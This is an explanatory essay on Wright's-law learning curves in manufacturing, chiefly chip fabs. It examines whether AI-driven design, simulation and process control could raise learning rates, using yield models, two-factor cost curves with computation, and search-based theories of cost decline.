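# Could AI-driven design and process control raise manufacturing learning rates above historical norms?

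## Learning curves and chip manufacture in brief

A learning curve relates the cost of making one unit of a product to cumulative production, the total number of units made so far. In many industries, unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. That percentage is the learning rate (unrelated to the training setting of the same name in machine learning). The question is whether artificial intelligence (AI), used in product design and factory control, could raise the learning rate above past levels, or make cost depend less on units built and more on computation.

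Some writers think AI is already speeding up manufacturing learning. Rosenthal and Zuckerman (2025), in *AI and the Learning Curve*, a Wall Street Journal article, argue that simulation lets manufacturers gain experience before production, at almost no cost. "The learning curve doesn't only steepen," they write. "It collapses." Judging such a claim requires knowing how fast costs fell before AI, how precisely that rate can be measured, and roughly what happens inside a factory. Chip factories, or fabs, are the main case here because AI runs on the chips they make, and because engineers can measure much of their learning by the share of chips that work.

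### Wright's law

The modern study of learning curves goes back to Theodore Wright, who in 1936 published an analysis of what it cost to build aircraft. Wright's law has the form

cost = a × N^(-b)

where N is cumulative production, a is the cost of the first unit, and b is the learning exponent. Doubling N multiplies the cost by 2^(-b), so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(-b). Part of the literature reports 2^(-b) itself, under the name "progress ratio", which invites confusion: a progress ratio of 80% is a learning rate of 20%. Halving the cost takes 1/b doublings.

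| Learning exponent (b) | Learning rate | Doublings needed to halve cost | Growth in cumulative production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 2-fold |
| 0.4 | 24% | 2.5 | about 6-fold |
| 0.33 | 21% | 3 | 8-fold |
| 0.2 | 13% | 5 | 32-fold |

A modest-looking rise in the learning rate therefore greatly reduces the production needed to cut costs. Cumulative production has to grow 32-fold to halve cost at a 13% learning rate, but only eightfold at 21%.

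When yearly output is constant, each doubling of cumulative output also takes longer than the last. A plant doubles its first-year total by the end of year two, again by the end of year four, and again by the end of year eight. Cost falls at a steady yearly rate only while production grows exponentially.

### What industries have achieved

The usual rule of thumb is a learning rate of 20%, meaning that the 200th item costs 80% as much as the 100th. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) gives this as a typical reported value, but rates vary widely. *Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2018) cites a 1984 review by Dutton and Thomas in which the vast majority of learning rates lay between 5% and 40%. Minerals and fossil fuels mostly have learning rates near zero, because their costs have not fallen significantly over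 the long run.

The best-known collection of such records is in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013). It covers yearly production volumes and costs or prices for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy sources and beer, over spans of 10 to 39 years. Rates of improvement varied greatly. "Information technologies improve the fastest," Jessika Trancik, one of the four researchers, said in MIT News' *How to predict the progress of technology*, though solar cells also improved very quickly.

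*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) lists fitted exponents for 51 products, most of them from the same database. The exponents convert to learning rates of 5% for wind turbines, 13% for primary aluminum, 15% for beer, 23% for solar modules, 38% for memory chips and 44% for transistors. The median of all 51 is about 34%, well above the rule of thumb.

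However, that middle value is not a better norm. The database consists of curves that earlier researchers thought worth publishing, and a large part of it covers chemicals from a single 1972 source. Lafond and colleagues also had to estimate how much each industry had produced before its records begin, and their correction inflates the exponent of any product whose output grows slowly. Milk output grew by less than 1% a year, and its estimated learning rate is an implausible 83% per doubling. They also question the traditional 20%, which they trace to early studies that almost surely suffered from sample bias. A range of 5% to 40% is about as much as the record supports for industry in general, so a factory's learning rate of 30% is not remarkable in itself, but it would be if the same industry used to have a rate of 15%.

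An industry's learning rate can also change over time. *From Sputnik to Starship* reports a statistical test for a break in the trend of space launch costs. The test suggests that cost has fallen faster with each doubling since 2010 than it did before.

The standard estimate for chips comes from Irwin and Klenow (1994), *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*. They studied dynamic random access memory (DRAM), the working memory of most computers, using quarterly shipments by 32 firms from 1974 to 1992. In that period, DRAM went through seven generations, from about 4 thousand bits of storage per chip to 16 million. Data on each firm's costs did not exist, so Irwin and Klenow inferred the costs from market prices, each firm's market share and the sensitivity of demand to price. The learning rate ranged from 10% to 27% across generations and averaged 20%, below the 28%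 long repeated in policy reports.

Irwin and Klenow's 20% is probably lower than the 38% in Lafond and colleagues' list because the two figures measure different things. Irwin and Klenow fitted a separate curve to each generation of chip, while the longer series covers 37 years and so also includes the gains from moving to new generations. Both are legitimate, but anyone who compares an AI-era figure with a historical rate for chips needs to know which of the two it matches.

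Irwin and Klenow also found that a firm learned about three times as much from one more chip of its own as from one more chip of a rival's. Experience with one generation of chips helped noticeably with the next in only two of seven cases, so firms had to learn most generations almost from scratch. A later study of the same industry, *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, finds smaller learning effects once it allows for firms that make several products at once. It also finds that learning is fastest at the start of a product's life.

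### How uncertain a fitted rate is

A published learning rate is an estimate from a short and noisy series, and Lafond and colleagues worked out how far wrong it is likely to be. In their model, each year's change in the logarithm of cost equals the exponent times that year's change in the logarithm of cumulative production, plus a random shock. The shocks do not cancel: a bad year moves the whole later path. If cumulative production grows steadily, the expected squared error of a forecast (in logarithms) is roughly

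σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

where σ is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of yearly changes in the data. The first term covers shocks still to come. The second comes from having the slope slightly wrong, and it grows with the square of τ because a wrong slope takes the forecast further off course every year. Lafond and colleagues tested the method by hindcasting, that is, by standing at a past date, forecasting from the data before it and comparing the result with what followed. The errors for the 51 products were about as large as the theory predicts.

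The solar module price series has 40 yearly changes and shocks of about 0.145. With a correction for shocks that partly carry over from year to year, the formula gives a 95% range of roughly a factor of three in either direction for the price ten years ahead. This assumes that future production is known exactly. With only five yearly changes, the range widens to a factor of six.

The learning rate itself is just as uncertain. For solar, the exponent in the same model is 0.38 with a standard error of about 0.07, so even with four decades of data, the learning rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 30%. With five years of equally noisy data, the range would be zero to about 40%. A recent change in factory methods has only a few years of data, so it is hard to tell even whether cost fell once or began to fall at a lasting faster rate.

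A second difficulty is that Wright's law is hard to distinguish from a generalized Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time whatever the volume of production, and more years of data do not necessarily help. When Nagy and colleagues compared several formulas by hindcasting, Wright's law did best, but the generalized Moore's law came close behind. Devendra Sahal had pointed out the reason in 1979. If cumulative production grows at a constant rate g and cost falls at a constant rate m, eliminating time from the two equations gives Wright's law with exponent b = m/g. Almost every technology in the database grew in roughly this way.

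A fitted learning rate can rise even when nothing about learning has changed. If an industry's costs fall by 10% a year because of outside research while its cumulative production grows by 30% a year (both as logarithmic rates), the fitted exponent is one third, which gives a learning rate of 21%. If growth in cumulative production slows to 15% while the research continues to cut costs at the same rate, the exponent doubles and the learning rate rises to 37%. An analyst who looked only at the curve might wrongly attribute the increase to a recently installed technology, such as AI.

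Irwin and Klenow's results show the same weakness. Their average learning rate looks reliable, but their figures for single generations look much less so. When they added a time trend to one version of their estimates, the average only fell from 20% to 18%, but the rate for the 1-megabit generation dropped from 18% to 1%, and the rate for the 4-megabit generation rose from 19% to 32%.

Nagy and colleagues note that separating the two laws requires industries whose production did not grow exponentially, and their database has too few. Wartime production offers one test. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) cites a study of the Second World War which found that demand did drive prices down, as Wright's law implies, but that a simple exponential trend predicted prices about as well. The same paper describes Wright's law as the standard choice for forecasting, with "strong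 dissenters" who favor Moore's law. So cumulative production probably does lower cost, but nobody has settled how much of the historical decline it accounts for.

### How a fab makes chips

A fab makes chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that are usually 300 millimeters across. Each wafer holds dozens to thousands of identical chips, and the fab builds their circuits layer by layer. One machine deposits a thin film, another projects a pattern onto it with light, another etches away the parts that the pattern leaves open, and others clean or polish the surface or implant atoms in it. These steps repeat for each layer. An advanced process has many hundreds of steps, and the cycle time, from bare wafer to finished wafer, runs to months.

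Each step follows a recipe, which is a set of tool settings such as pressure, power, gas flow and temperature. For each new process node (a generation of chip-making technology, such as TSMC's N2 or Intel's 18A), engineers have to find a recipe for every step. The recipes also have to work together, because a film that is slightly too thick at one step can spoil the etch at the next. Tools drift as parts wear and residue builds up on chamber walls, so a recipe that was right last month may need adjustment.

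Engineers monitor the process through metrology, the physical measurement of wafers during production. Measurement takes time and expensive equipment and does not improve the wafer, so a fab measures only a sample of wafers, and only a few points on each. A tool that goes slightly wrong may process many wafers before anyone notices. Some faults stay hidden until the electrical test of the finished chips, weeks or months after the step that caused them.

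The faults that matter most are the ones that kill a chip: a dust particle, a broken line, two wires that touch. Their number per unit of wafer area is the defect density, and the share of chips that work is the yield. If killer defects fall at random and independently across the wafer, a chip of a given area carries on average area × defect density of them. The probability that it carries none is

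yield = exp(−area × defect density)

A chip of 1 cm² yields 61% at 0.5 defects per cm² and 90% at 0.1. Large chips suffer far more. At 0.1 defects per cm², a chip of 8 cm², about the size of a large AI processor, yields only 45%, and at 0.5 it yields 2%. (Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more chips untouched than the simple formula predicts, and fabs use refined versions of it.)

The formula also shows how clean each step has to be. If each of a process's 500 steps adds just one killer defect per 1,000 cm², the total is 0.5 per cm², and the yield of a 1 cm² chip is again 61%.

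A fab pays for the whole wafer, including the chips that don't work, so cost per working chip is inversely proportional to yield. Raising yield from 61% to 90% cuts that cost by about a third. The gains can be much larger early in a product's life. Irwin and Klenow describe chips for which as much as 90% of output was scrapped at first and less than 10% later. At a constant cost per wafer, that change cuts the cost of a working chip by a factor of about nine, roughly the same reduction as ten doublings of cumulative output at a 20% learning rate. They also cite an OECD estimate that yield factors accounted for roughly 80% of the cost of making a 64-kilobit memory chip in 1982.

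This climb from low to mature yield is called the yield ramp, and its savings are limited. At 90% yield, eliminating every remaining defect would lower the cost of a working chip by only 10%. Further savings have to come from cheaper wafers, more output per machine, or more circuitry in the same area.

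## Deciding what counts as a higher learning rate

The claim that AI speeds up manufacturing learning, or that the learning curve "collapses", could mean that costs drop once, that each doubling of output cuts cost by more than it used to, or that cost falls as a company uses more computation, even if its factories produce no more units.

In Wright's law, cost = a × N^(-b), where N is cumulative output. A one-time shift lowers a without changing b, so the whole curve drops and cost then falls at the old learning rate. A slope change raises b. If cost falls with computation while cumulative output stays the same, no constant values of a and b can describe the decline, because the formula has no variable for computation.

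### A shift and a slope change in numbers

Suppose a factory has a learning rate of 20%, so that b is about 0.32, and AI tools let its engineers learn ten times as much from every unit. Its N units of experience now count as 10N, which multiplies unit cost by 10^(-0.32), or 0.48, a fall of 52%. The next doubling of cumulative output takes effective experience from 10N to 20N, which is still a doubling, so it cuts unit cost by the usual 20%.

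Now suppose the tools instead raise the learning rate to 30%, with no immediate drop in cost. With a starting cost of 100, the paths compare as follows.

| Doublings of cumulative production | No AI (20%) | One-time shift, then 20% | Slope change to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 48 | 100 |
| 1 | 80 | 38 | 70 |
| 3 | 51 | 24 | 34 |
| 5 | 33 | 16 | 17 |
| 8 | 17 | 8 | 6 |
| 10 | 11 | 5 | 3 |

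The steeper curve overtakes the shifted one only after about 5.5 doublings, when cumulative production has grown 47-fold. An industry whose cumulative production grows by 30% a year needs almost 15 years to reach that point. Over a decade, a large one-time shift can therefore easily be worth more than a permanently higher learning rate, although the higher rate's advantage keeps growing after the curves cross.

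A shift can also arrive gradually, which makes it easy to mistake for a change in slope. Suppose each unit made after the factory adopts AI adds ten times as much experience as each earlier unit. When cumulative production has doubled, effective experience has grown 11-fold and cost has fallen by 54%. The next three doublings cut cost by 28%, 23% and 22%, as the learning rate falls back toward 20%. An analyst with data on only the first two doublings would find a learning rate of over 40% and might well extrapolate it.

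### Whether intelligence changes the slope

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argued about this with a commenter on the online forum LessWrong in 2025. They were discussing *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), which used the learning rates of past industries to forecast how quickly robots could build more robots. The commenter thought that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, should need fewer doublings than people do to halve a cost, because it would learn faster, run fewer experiments and need less hands-on practice.

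Davidson replied that learning faster does not by itself change the slope of the learning curve. If a superintelligence learned ten times as much from each robot, it would need only 10 billion robots to reach the speed of production that human engineers would reach with 100 billion. After that jump, progress would follow the old pattern.

The commenter then turned the argument around by imagining mediocre ten-year-olds running a robot company on their rich parents' money. If ability only multiplies what a producer learns per unit, the children suffer a fixed penalty, say tenfold. Once they make a million robots a year, their robots should be as good and as cheap as Tesla's are at 100,000 a year. That is hard to believe, and Davidson doubted it too. He guessed that the children would get stuck, and might never make a working robot or get the price below some enormous figure. This was a real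 concession, because a fixed multiplier would only slow their progress.

Davidson also objected to a steeper slope because the advantage per unit would have to keep growing. Suppose an AI producer with a 30% learning rate and a human producer with a 20% rate, as above, start with the same cost and cumulative production. After the AI producer increases its cumulative production 10-fold, the human producer needs a 40-fold increase to match its cost, so the AI producer's experience is worth four times as much per unit. This ratio reaches 62 after a 1,000-fold increase and about 3,900 after a million-fold increase. Davidson saw no reason to expect it to rise like this.

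The commenter gave two reasons. The first is that the ratio becomes extreme whenever one producer hits a plateau and another does not, because no amount of further production will let the stuck producer catch up. Firewood, for example, probably cost about the same for hundreds of thousands of years, however much people gathered, until loggers began using machines. The second is that capable people often get right the first time what others find only by long trial and error. Modern engineers can calculate how strong a rope bridge has to be, while an ancient culture might have had to build a thousand bridges that broke or used too much rope to learn the same thing.

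These examples show that the ratio can be enormous. They are weaker evidence that it keeps growing, because skipping a thousand failed bridges is a one-time gain. Davidson interpreted the plateau case as a single curve that AI keeps descending after humans stop, rather than two curves with different slopes. He compared the bridge case to the invention of the scientific method. A superintelligence might find equally large improvements in how to develop technology and learn perhaps 10,000 times as much per unit. Those improvements could come in one huge shift or gradually, and gradual improvements would look like a permanently steeper curve.

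He also allowed that the slope itself could change. Costs may fall ever more slowly because people get exponentially worse at improving a technology as it becomes more complex, a problem that would affect a superintelligence less. But he thought the usual reason was that the improvements themselves take exponentially more work, whoever does it. The commenter ended up expecting some combination of steeper slopes and several one-time gains. Their views were much closer by the end, though neither had offered any cost data.

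The commenter had predicted that such data would show different slopes at different car companies. Davidson agreed, but expected the slopes to converge over a long enough run of production. A 1945 study of American shipyards provides some evidence of such differences, finding that rates of cost reduction varied more between yards than between types of ship within a yard. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), who cite the study in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, take this as support for the idea that good management speeds up learning. But the yards' wartime record covers only a few years, so it cannot rule out the convergence Davidson expected.

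Plateaus complicate the choice of a baseline. Suppose that $30 of a $100 product's cost never changes, while the other $70 falls by 20% with each doubling. After five doublings the product costs $53, and the next doubling cuts that by only 9%. If AI then made the fixed $30 fall at the same 20% rate, the measured learning rate would rise from 9% to 20%. That would be valuable, but it would only return the industry to its historical norm.

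Repeated shifts, by contrast, are equivalent to a steeper slope. If each doubling of output brings both the usual 20% reduction and a new 12.5% shift, cost falls by 30%. To produce those shifts, a factory would have to learn about half as much again from each unit every time output doubled. A stream of better AI tools might achieve this, though a single unchanging tool can't. The faster decline would then depend on progress in AI, and a formula that contains only output will give the wrong forecast once AI stops improving in step with output.

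### Adding computation to the curve

Energy economists faced a similar problem with research, which also lowers costs but is not included in Wright's law. Barreto and Kypreos, in *Endogenizing R&D and market experience in the "bottom-up" energy-systems ERIS model*, made the investment cost of each technology depend on both its cumulative capacity and a "knowledge stock". Research spending adds to this stock with a lag, and the stock loses value over time. Jamasb (2007) calls these two effects learning by doing and learning by research.

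The usual version of this two-factor curve multiplies two power laws. With computation in place of research, it becomes

cost = a × N^(-b) × K^(-c)

where K is the total computation a company has spent on improving the product and the process, for example on simulations or on searches for better recipes. K could also include gains in the efficiency of AI software, since a better algorithm does the same work with less computing.

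Nobody has established values of b and c for a modern factory, so the values used here, b = 0.32 and c = 0.1, are only illustrative. Doubling output with K constant cuts cost by 20%, as before, and doubling K with output constant cuts it by 7%. Four doublings of K cut cost by 24%, and halving cost through computation alone takes ten doublings, or a roughly 1,000-fold increase.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer cite Funk and Magee, who showed in 2014 that technologies improve significantly before anyone produces them commercially. Progress without production is therefore not new, but AI might change how large c is and how fast K grows.

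Now suppose that K doubles r times for each doubling of cumulative output. Then K grows in proportion to N^r, and the two-factor curve reduces to

cost = constant × N^(-(b + c × r))

Fitting Wright's law to output alone will therefore give an exponent of b + c × r. With r = 4, the exponent is 0.72 and the apparent learning rate is 39%, even though the factory still learns the same amount from each unit.

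A value of 4 is plausible. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. Together, these give at least one and a half doublings a year on a constant budget. If a company's cumulative output grows by 30% a year, it doubles about every 2.6 years, and K doubles about four times in that period.

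The apparent learning rate would stay at 39% only while r stayed the same. If output began to grow so fast that K doubled only once per doubling of output, the rate would drop to 25%. If production stopped, the one-factor curve would forecast a constant cost, even though computation would keep lowering it. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) makes the same point about research, and suggests modeling it separately from production when the two grow at different rates.

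The two variables are easy to mix up even in careful work. Davidson and Hadshar's table of past industries lists how many times production must double to halve cost, but its figure for Moore's law, 0.2, comes from a paper that counts doublings of cumulative research spending, not of chips made. Treated as a production figure, 0.2 would imply a learning rate of 97%, far above anything in the production records.

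Taken literally, the formula implies that enough computation could bring the cost of the first unit close to zero. In practice, a simulation of an etching tool is only as good as the measurements of real wafers behind it, so c probably depends on how much a fab has already produced. *A two-factor learning model for private sector industrial firms* (Boucher, 2021) also argues for considering a different form for private companies. Like the knowledge stock, computation takes effect after a lag and loses value. A better recipe affects the yield of finished wafers only after months of cycle time, and a model trained on one process node may be of little use on the next. Leaving the computing bill out of unit cost will also make c look larger than it is.

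### Why the data rarely separate them

In logarithms, the two-factor curve is a straight-line relation:

log cost = log a − b × log N − c × log K

If log K always rises by four times as much as log N, the data fix only the sum b + 4c. Any pair of values with the right sum fits the past equally well. In the example the sum is 0.72, and these are three of the possibilities:

| What lowers cost | b | c | Fall in cost if output doubles and K is constant | Fall in cost if K doubles four times and output stops |
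|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production alone | 0.72 | 0 | 39% | 0% |
| Both | 0.32 | 0.1 | 20% | 24% |
| Computation alone | 0 | 0.18 | 0% | 39% |

The three lead to completely different forecasts.

Real series never move in perfect step, and in principle the small differences in their movements are enough to estimate b and c. But cumulative production provides very little of this variation because, as Lafond and colleagues explain in their work on forecast errors, adding up production smooths out its fluctuations. For American military aircraft procurement between January 1942 and January 1944, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer calculate that the monthly growth rate of production typically varied by 4.7 percentage points, and that of cumulative production by only 0.6. Cumulative computation would be smooth for the same reason. When both series rise smoothly, estimates of b and c have large errors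 and can change greatly with a minor change in method.

Cause can also run from cost to production, because cheaper products sell better. The economist William Nordhaus showed what this does to a fitted curve with a simple model, which Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer set out. Let outside progress cut cost at a rate m per year, let demand grow at a rate d for reasons unrelated to price, and let each 1% fall in price raise sales by ε%. The fitted exponent is then

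(m + b × d) / (d + m × ε)

If there is no learning from production (b = 0), m and d are both 10% a year and ε is 1, the fitted exponent is 0.5, and the analyst still finds a learning rate of 29%. Chips have an additional loop of this kind, since cheaper chips make computation cheaper, which helps K grow.

Companies' choices also link the two variables. A study of the chemical industry by Sinclair and colleagues, which Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer also describe, found the closest link between experience and cost in products that had their own process research projects. Companies gain more from research on products they make in bulk, and they will probably use most of their computation on those products too.

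### Data that could separate them

To estimate b and c separately, an analyst needs periods or places in which output and computation changed independently. The Second World War is the best historical case for studying the effect of output. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer studied American military production, where demand depended much more on military needs than on price, and where output rose steeply, leveled off and then fell. Production of Ford's M-20 armored car began in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month that September and had dropped sharply by the spring of 1944, yet the labor needed per car kept falling more or less continuously.

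Their second factor was time rather than computation, but the statistical problem is nearly the same, because K^(-c) declines exponentially over time if K grows at a steady rate. When they added a time trend, the learning rate fell from 16% to 14% in data on labor hours for 152 aircraft, ships and vehicles, from 7% to 4% in unit costs for 523 products, and from 12% to 7% in price indices for military contracts. The trend accounted for 33%, 60% and 54% of the total decline in hours, costs and prices, respectively.

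So production and outside progress appear to have mattered about equally, and fitting on production alone overstated its effect in all three data sets. The contract result is the least certain. When the researchers gave each branch of the military its own time trend, the effect of experience disappeared, although the errors were too large to rule out the original estimate. They also had no monthly data on research spending by product, so some of what they attribute to experience may come from research that grew alongside it. Computation creates the same ambiguity today.

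The three sets also measure different things. Labor hours per unit fell by about 6.6% a month, while unit costs and contract prices fell by only 0.8%. The gap is partly because the labor data come mostly from aircraft, which improved unusually fast, and may also reflect new machinery that replaced labor. Either way, a fall in labor hours after a factory adopts AI is poor evidence that total cost fell as much.

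For AI, a slump in demand would be informative if fabs cut their output while their spending on computation kept rising. A comparison between similar production lines would be better. If a company installed the same tool on some lines a year before others, and chose the early lines at random, the difference in cost would show the tool's effect without assuming a learning curve. The company would also have to record how much computation it used on each product, and run the comparison for several doublings of output to distinguish a gradual shift from a true change in slope. In the example of the gradual shift, the learning rate fell from 54% in the first doubling to 22% by the fourth, while after a true change in slope to 30% it would still be 30%.

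## Explaining why costs fall with output

Wright's law describes how costs fall as output grows but does not explain why. Whether AI could raise the learning exponent b depends on what produces that exponent. Economists and engineers have proposed several mechanisms, and AI would have to change something different in each.

### Random search for cheaper methods

*Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* (Muth, 1986) explains the learning curve as the result of random search. A producer tries new methods from a fixed pool and switches whenever one is cheaper than the method in use. Unit cost is therefore the lowest among the methods tried so far.

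Measure cost as a fraction of its highest possible value, and suppose that a random method has a chance c^k of costing less than c. For small c, the chance that n draws all cost more than c is

(1 − c^k)^n ≈ exp(−n × c^k)

The probability that at least one of n draws costs less than c depends only on n × c^k. Doubling n therefore has the same effect as dividing every cost by 2^(1/k), so the typical best cost falls as n^(-1/k). If each unit produced allows one draw, n is cumulative production and the learning-curve exponent b is 1/k. With k = 3, the learning rate is 21%.

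Progress slows because the better the current method is, the harder it is to beat. With k = 3, halving the cost cuts the chance that the next draw is an improvement to an eighth, so each halving takes an eightfold rise in cumulative production. A process would have k = 3 if, for example, it had three settings, each of which added cost in proportion to its distance from its ideal value. A random recipe would be cheap only if all three settings were nearly right, and the chance of that is proportional to the cube of the target cost.

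Muth's theory also fits the slow start, the irregular gains and the eventual end of cost reduction that many industries show. The best of 2n draws is as likely to be among the first n as the last n, so half of all doublings bring no improvement. In a factory with many separate steps, much of this luck averages out. But if the cost of a single step drops soon after an AI tool arrives, chance may well be the reason.

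The most obvious thing AI can add is more draws. If simulation or faster experiments let engineers try ten methods for every one they used to try, cost drops once. With k = 3, it ends up 54% lower, and the learning rate then returns to 21%.

The slope would change permanently only if the number of draws per unit kept rising. If draws per unit doubled with every doubling of cumulative output, the total number of draws, n, would grow as the square of output, and the learning rate would be 37%. After ten doublings, each unit would need about 1,000 times as many draws as at the start. This is another form of the two-factor curve, with computation supplying the extra draws.

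Better draws have the same effect as more draws unless their advantage grows as the target cost falls. Suppose an AI model discards nine out of ten proposals before anyone tests them, and all the discarded ones are bad. For low values of c, the chance that a tested proposal costs less than c rises from c^3 to 10 × c^3, the same effect as ten times as many draws. To turn c^3 into c^2, the model would have to raise the chance of success 10-fold when the target is a tenth of the highest cost, and 100-fold when it is a hundredth. Davidson doubted that an AI producer's advantage would keep growing in this way.

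Some tools could change k itself, though. In the example with three settings, the producer sees only the total cost, so it discards a good value for one setting whenever the other two are bad. If it could use sensors and a diagnostic model to measure how much each setting adds to the cost, it could keep the best value found for each. Every setting's cost would then fall as 1/n, k would drop from 3 to 1, and the learning rate would rise to 50%. Real settings interact, so a fab could expect only part of this gain.

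McNerney and colleagues, whose model also assumes random search, acknowledge that an intelligent designer should do better by using science and past designs. They suggest that each attempt could start from the current design instead of ignoring it. If every attempt had the same chance of cutting cost by the same percentage, cost would fall exponentially with the number of attempts, eventually faster than under any power law. But human engineers are intelligent designers too, and costs have still roughly followed power laws, so knowledge of the product evidently does not remove the slowdown by itself.

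The fixed pool of methods sets another limit. More draws exhaust the pool sooner but add nothing to it. Further progress then depends on methods from outside the pool, such as a new type of machine, which AI could help invent. Each such invention would start a new search from a lower cost.

### Parts that have to change together

In 2000, Auerswald and colleagues extended random search to products with many components, which can be physical parts or steps in a process. McNerney and colleagues simplified that model to derive its learning exponent. One component might be moving a box across a room, first by forklift and later by conveyor belt. Switching to the belt may affect the cost of other components, for example by taking up space that another machine needs. In the simplest version, a change to any component affects the costs of d components, including that one.

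Each attempt at innovation works as follows. The model picks a component at random, draws new costs for it and for the components that depend on it, and keeps the changes only if the total cost of that group falls. In the long run, the cost of the whole product follows Wright's law with

b = 1 / (γ × d*)

Here γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. With γ = 1, half of all improvements to an isolated component at least halve its cost, and with γ = 2 only a quarter do. The design complexity, d*, equals d when every component affects the same number of others. It matters because a change succeeds only if d new costs are low together, as with the three settings above. The total number of components does not affect the final slope, but a product with more components takes longer to reach it.

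With γ = 1, lowering d* from 3 to 2 raises the learning rate from 21% to 29%. Cumulative production then has to grow only fourfold, instead of eightfold, to halve cost. This changes the slope of the cost curve, and the change lasts even if the producer makes no more attempts per unit than before.

When some components affect more parts than others, d* depends on the slowest-improving component rather than the average, because that component's share of the total cost grows as the others get cheaper. A component can improve through its own redesign or through the redesign of another component that affects it, and the easiest of these routes determines how fast it improves. In one simulation of a seven-component design, the slowest component had a value of 4 and the next slowest a value of 2, and the long-run learning rate was 16%. Bringing the slowest component down to 2 would raise the rate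 to 29%, while any amount of work on the other six would leave it at 16%.

Cost forecasts for electrolysers, the devices that split water to make hydrogen, show the same effect. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* describes a forecast in which each component has its own learning rate. The components with high learning rates get cheaper faster, until those with low rates make up most of the cost and the overall learning rate drops. AI that improved only some of a fab's steps could therefore raise the measured learning rate for a few doublings and then no longer affect it.

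AI might also lower γ, which McNerney and colleagues say depends partly on "the collective effectiveness of inventors". With d* = 3, a fall in γ from 1 to 0.75 would raise the learning rate from 21% to 27%. As with k, making every good outcome ten times as likely would not change γ, because γ describes how quickly better outcomes become rarer. The researchers also consider γ hard to measure independently, so it is an open question whether any past improvement in engineers' tools has lowered it.

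The effect of d* is easier to test. Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, compared 27 technologies whose performance improved by 3% to 65% a year. They estimated how strongly each technology's parts interact by searching its 100 most-cited patents for six words and word stems, such as "prevent", "undesirable" and "overcome", that tend to signal a conflict between parts or an unwanted side effect. Aircraft and electric power transmission had the highest counts, and CT scanners and superconductors had the lowest. The theory predicts that the rate of improvement is proportional to the inverse of this count. The correlation between the two was 0.56 (p = 0.002).

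This supports the idea that interactions slow progress, but not the exact formula. The correlation accounts for about a third of the variation between technologies, and word counts are a crude measure of engineering conflicts. In addition, Basnet and Magee measured improvement per year, whereas b measures improvement per doubling of output.

### Whether AI makes designs more modular

In a modular design, parts connect through a few fixed interfaces, so engineers can change one part without disturbing the rest, and d* is low. Human designers like modularity partly because nobody can keep every detail of a complex product in mind at once. AI design tools depend on it less. A program that minimizes today's cost will use any connection between parts that saves money, which could make the product cheaper now but harder to improve later.

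Experiments with simulated evolution suggest that whether a design turns out modular depends on what the designer selects for. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2012) notes that engineers who used evolution to design things had long struggled to get modular results. In its simulations, networks became modular once each connection was penalized, even when the task never changed, and modular networks then adapted faster. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, found that the same penalty also arranged the modules into a hierarchy. Their penalized networks performed better overall than unpenalized ones, so modularity need not make a product worse.

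The task can limit how far costs fall. *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (2026) evolved networks to forecast chaotic systems. Selection for accuracy reduced the networks' connection cost, but only within the range of modularity compatible with accurate forecasts.

The best evidence on designs by current AI systems comes from software. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) compared programs by humans and by AI agents that had passed the tests for an initial task. When an agent then tried to make the same further change to each, it failed more often on the agents' code. The clearest warning signs were small differences in how programs checked inputs and handled errors, which suggests hidden dependencies more than visibly tangled structure. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that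 code grew larger and more complex when programmers adopted suggestions from AI reviewers than when they adopted suggestions from humans.

These results suggest a tendency away from modularity, but it does not look fixed. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that AI agents differ more from each other than from humans on several measures of quality and maintenance. A developer could also reward an agent for code that is easy to change, much as the evolution experiments penalized connections. Nobody has yet shown that AI raises or lowers d* for a physical product or a factory process.

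Physics limits how far designers can isolate a machine's parts from each other. Basnet and Magee describe an argument by the engineer Daniel Whitney, who compared chips with machines that carry substantial power. A chip's circuits process information at very low power, so designers can isolate them. A machine works efficiently only if its parts match each other electrically or mechanically. It also produces side effects such as heat, and one part often has to serve several purposes to save weight and space.

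Whitney's contrast applies to the circuit, however, not the process that makes it. The steps in a fab depend heavily on each other, so the process can have a high d* even when the chip is modular. AI could lower d* by finding recipes that tolerate variation in earlier steps, even if those recipes cost somewhat more at first.

### Learning as a by-product of production

Search theories don't explain where attempts at improvement come from. The economist Kenneth Arrow tried to do so in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962). He called projections of past trends "a confession of ignorance" and complained that they gave policymakers nothing to act on. He proposed that knowledge is a by-product of production, because making things raises problems and people learn by solving them.

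According to Geanakoplos, in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, Arrow concluded from earlier research that people learn from new problems and not from repetitive ones. Yet Wright's data suggested that people could learn just by building more of the same airplane, since labor per airframe fell as N^(-1/3), where N is the cumulative number built. Arrow reconciled these findings by measuring experience as cumulative investment in machinery, because each new machine changes the conditions of work and so brings new problems.

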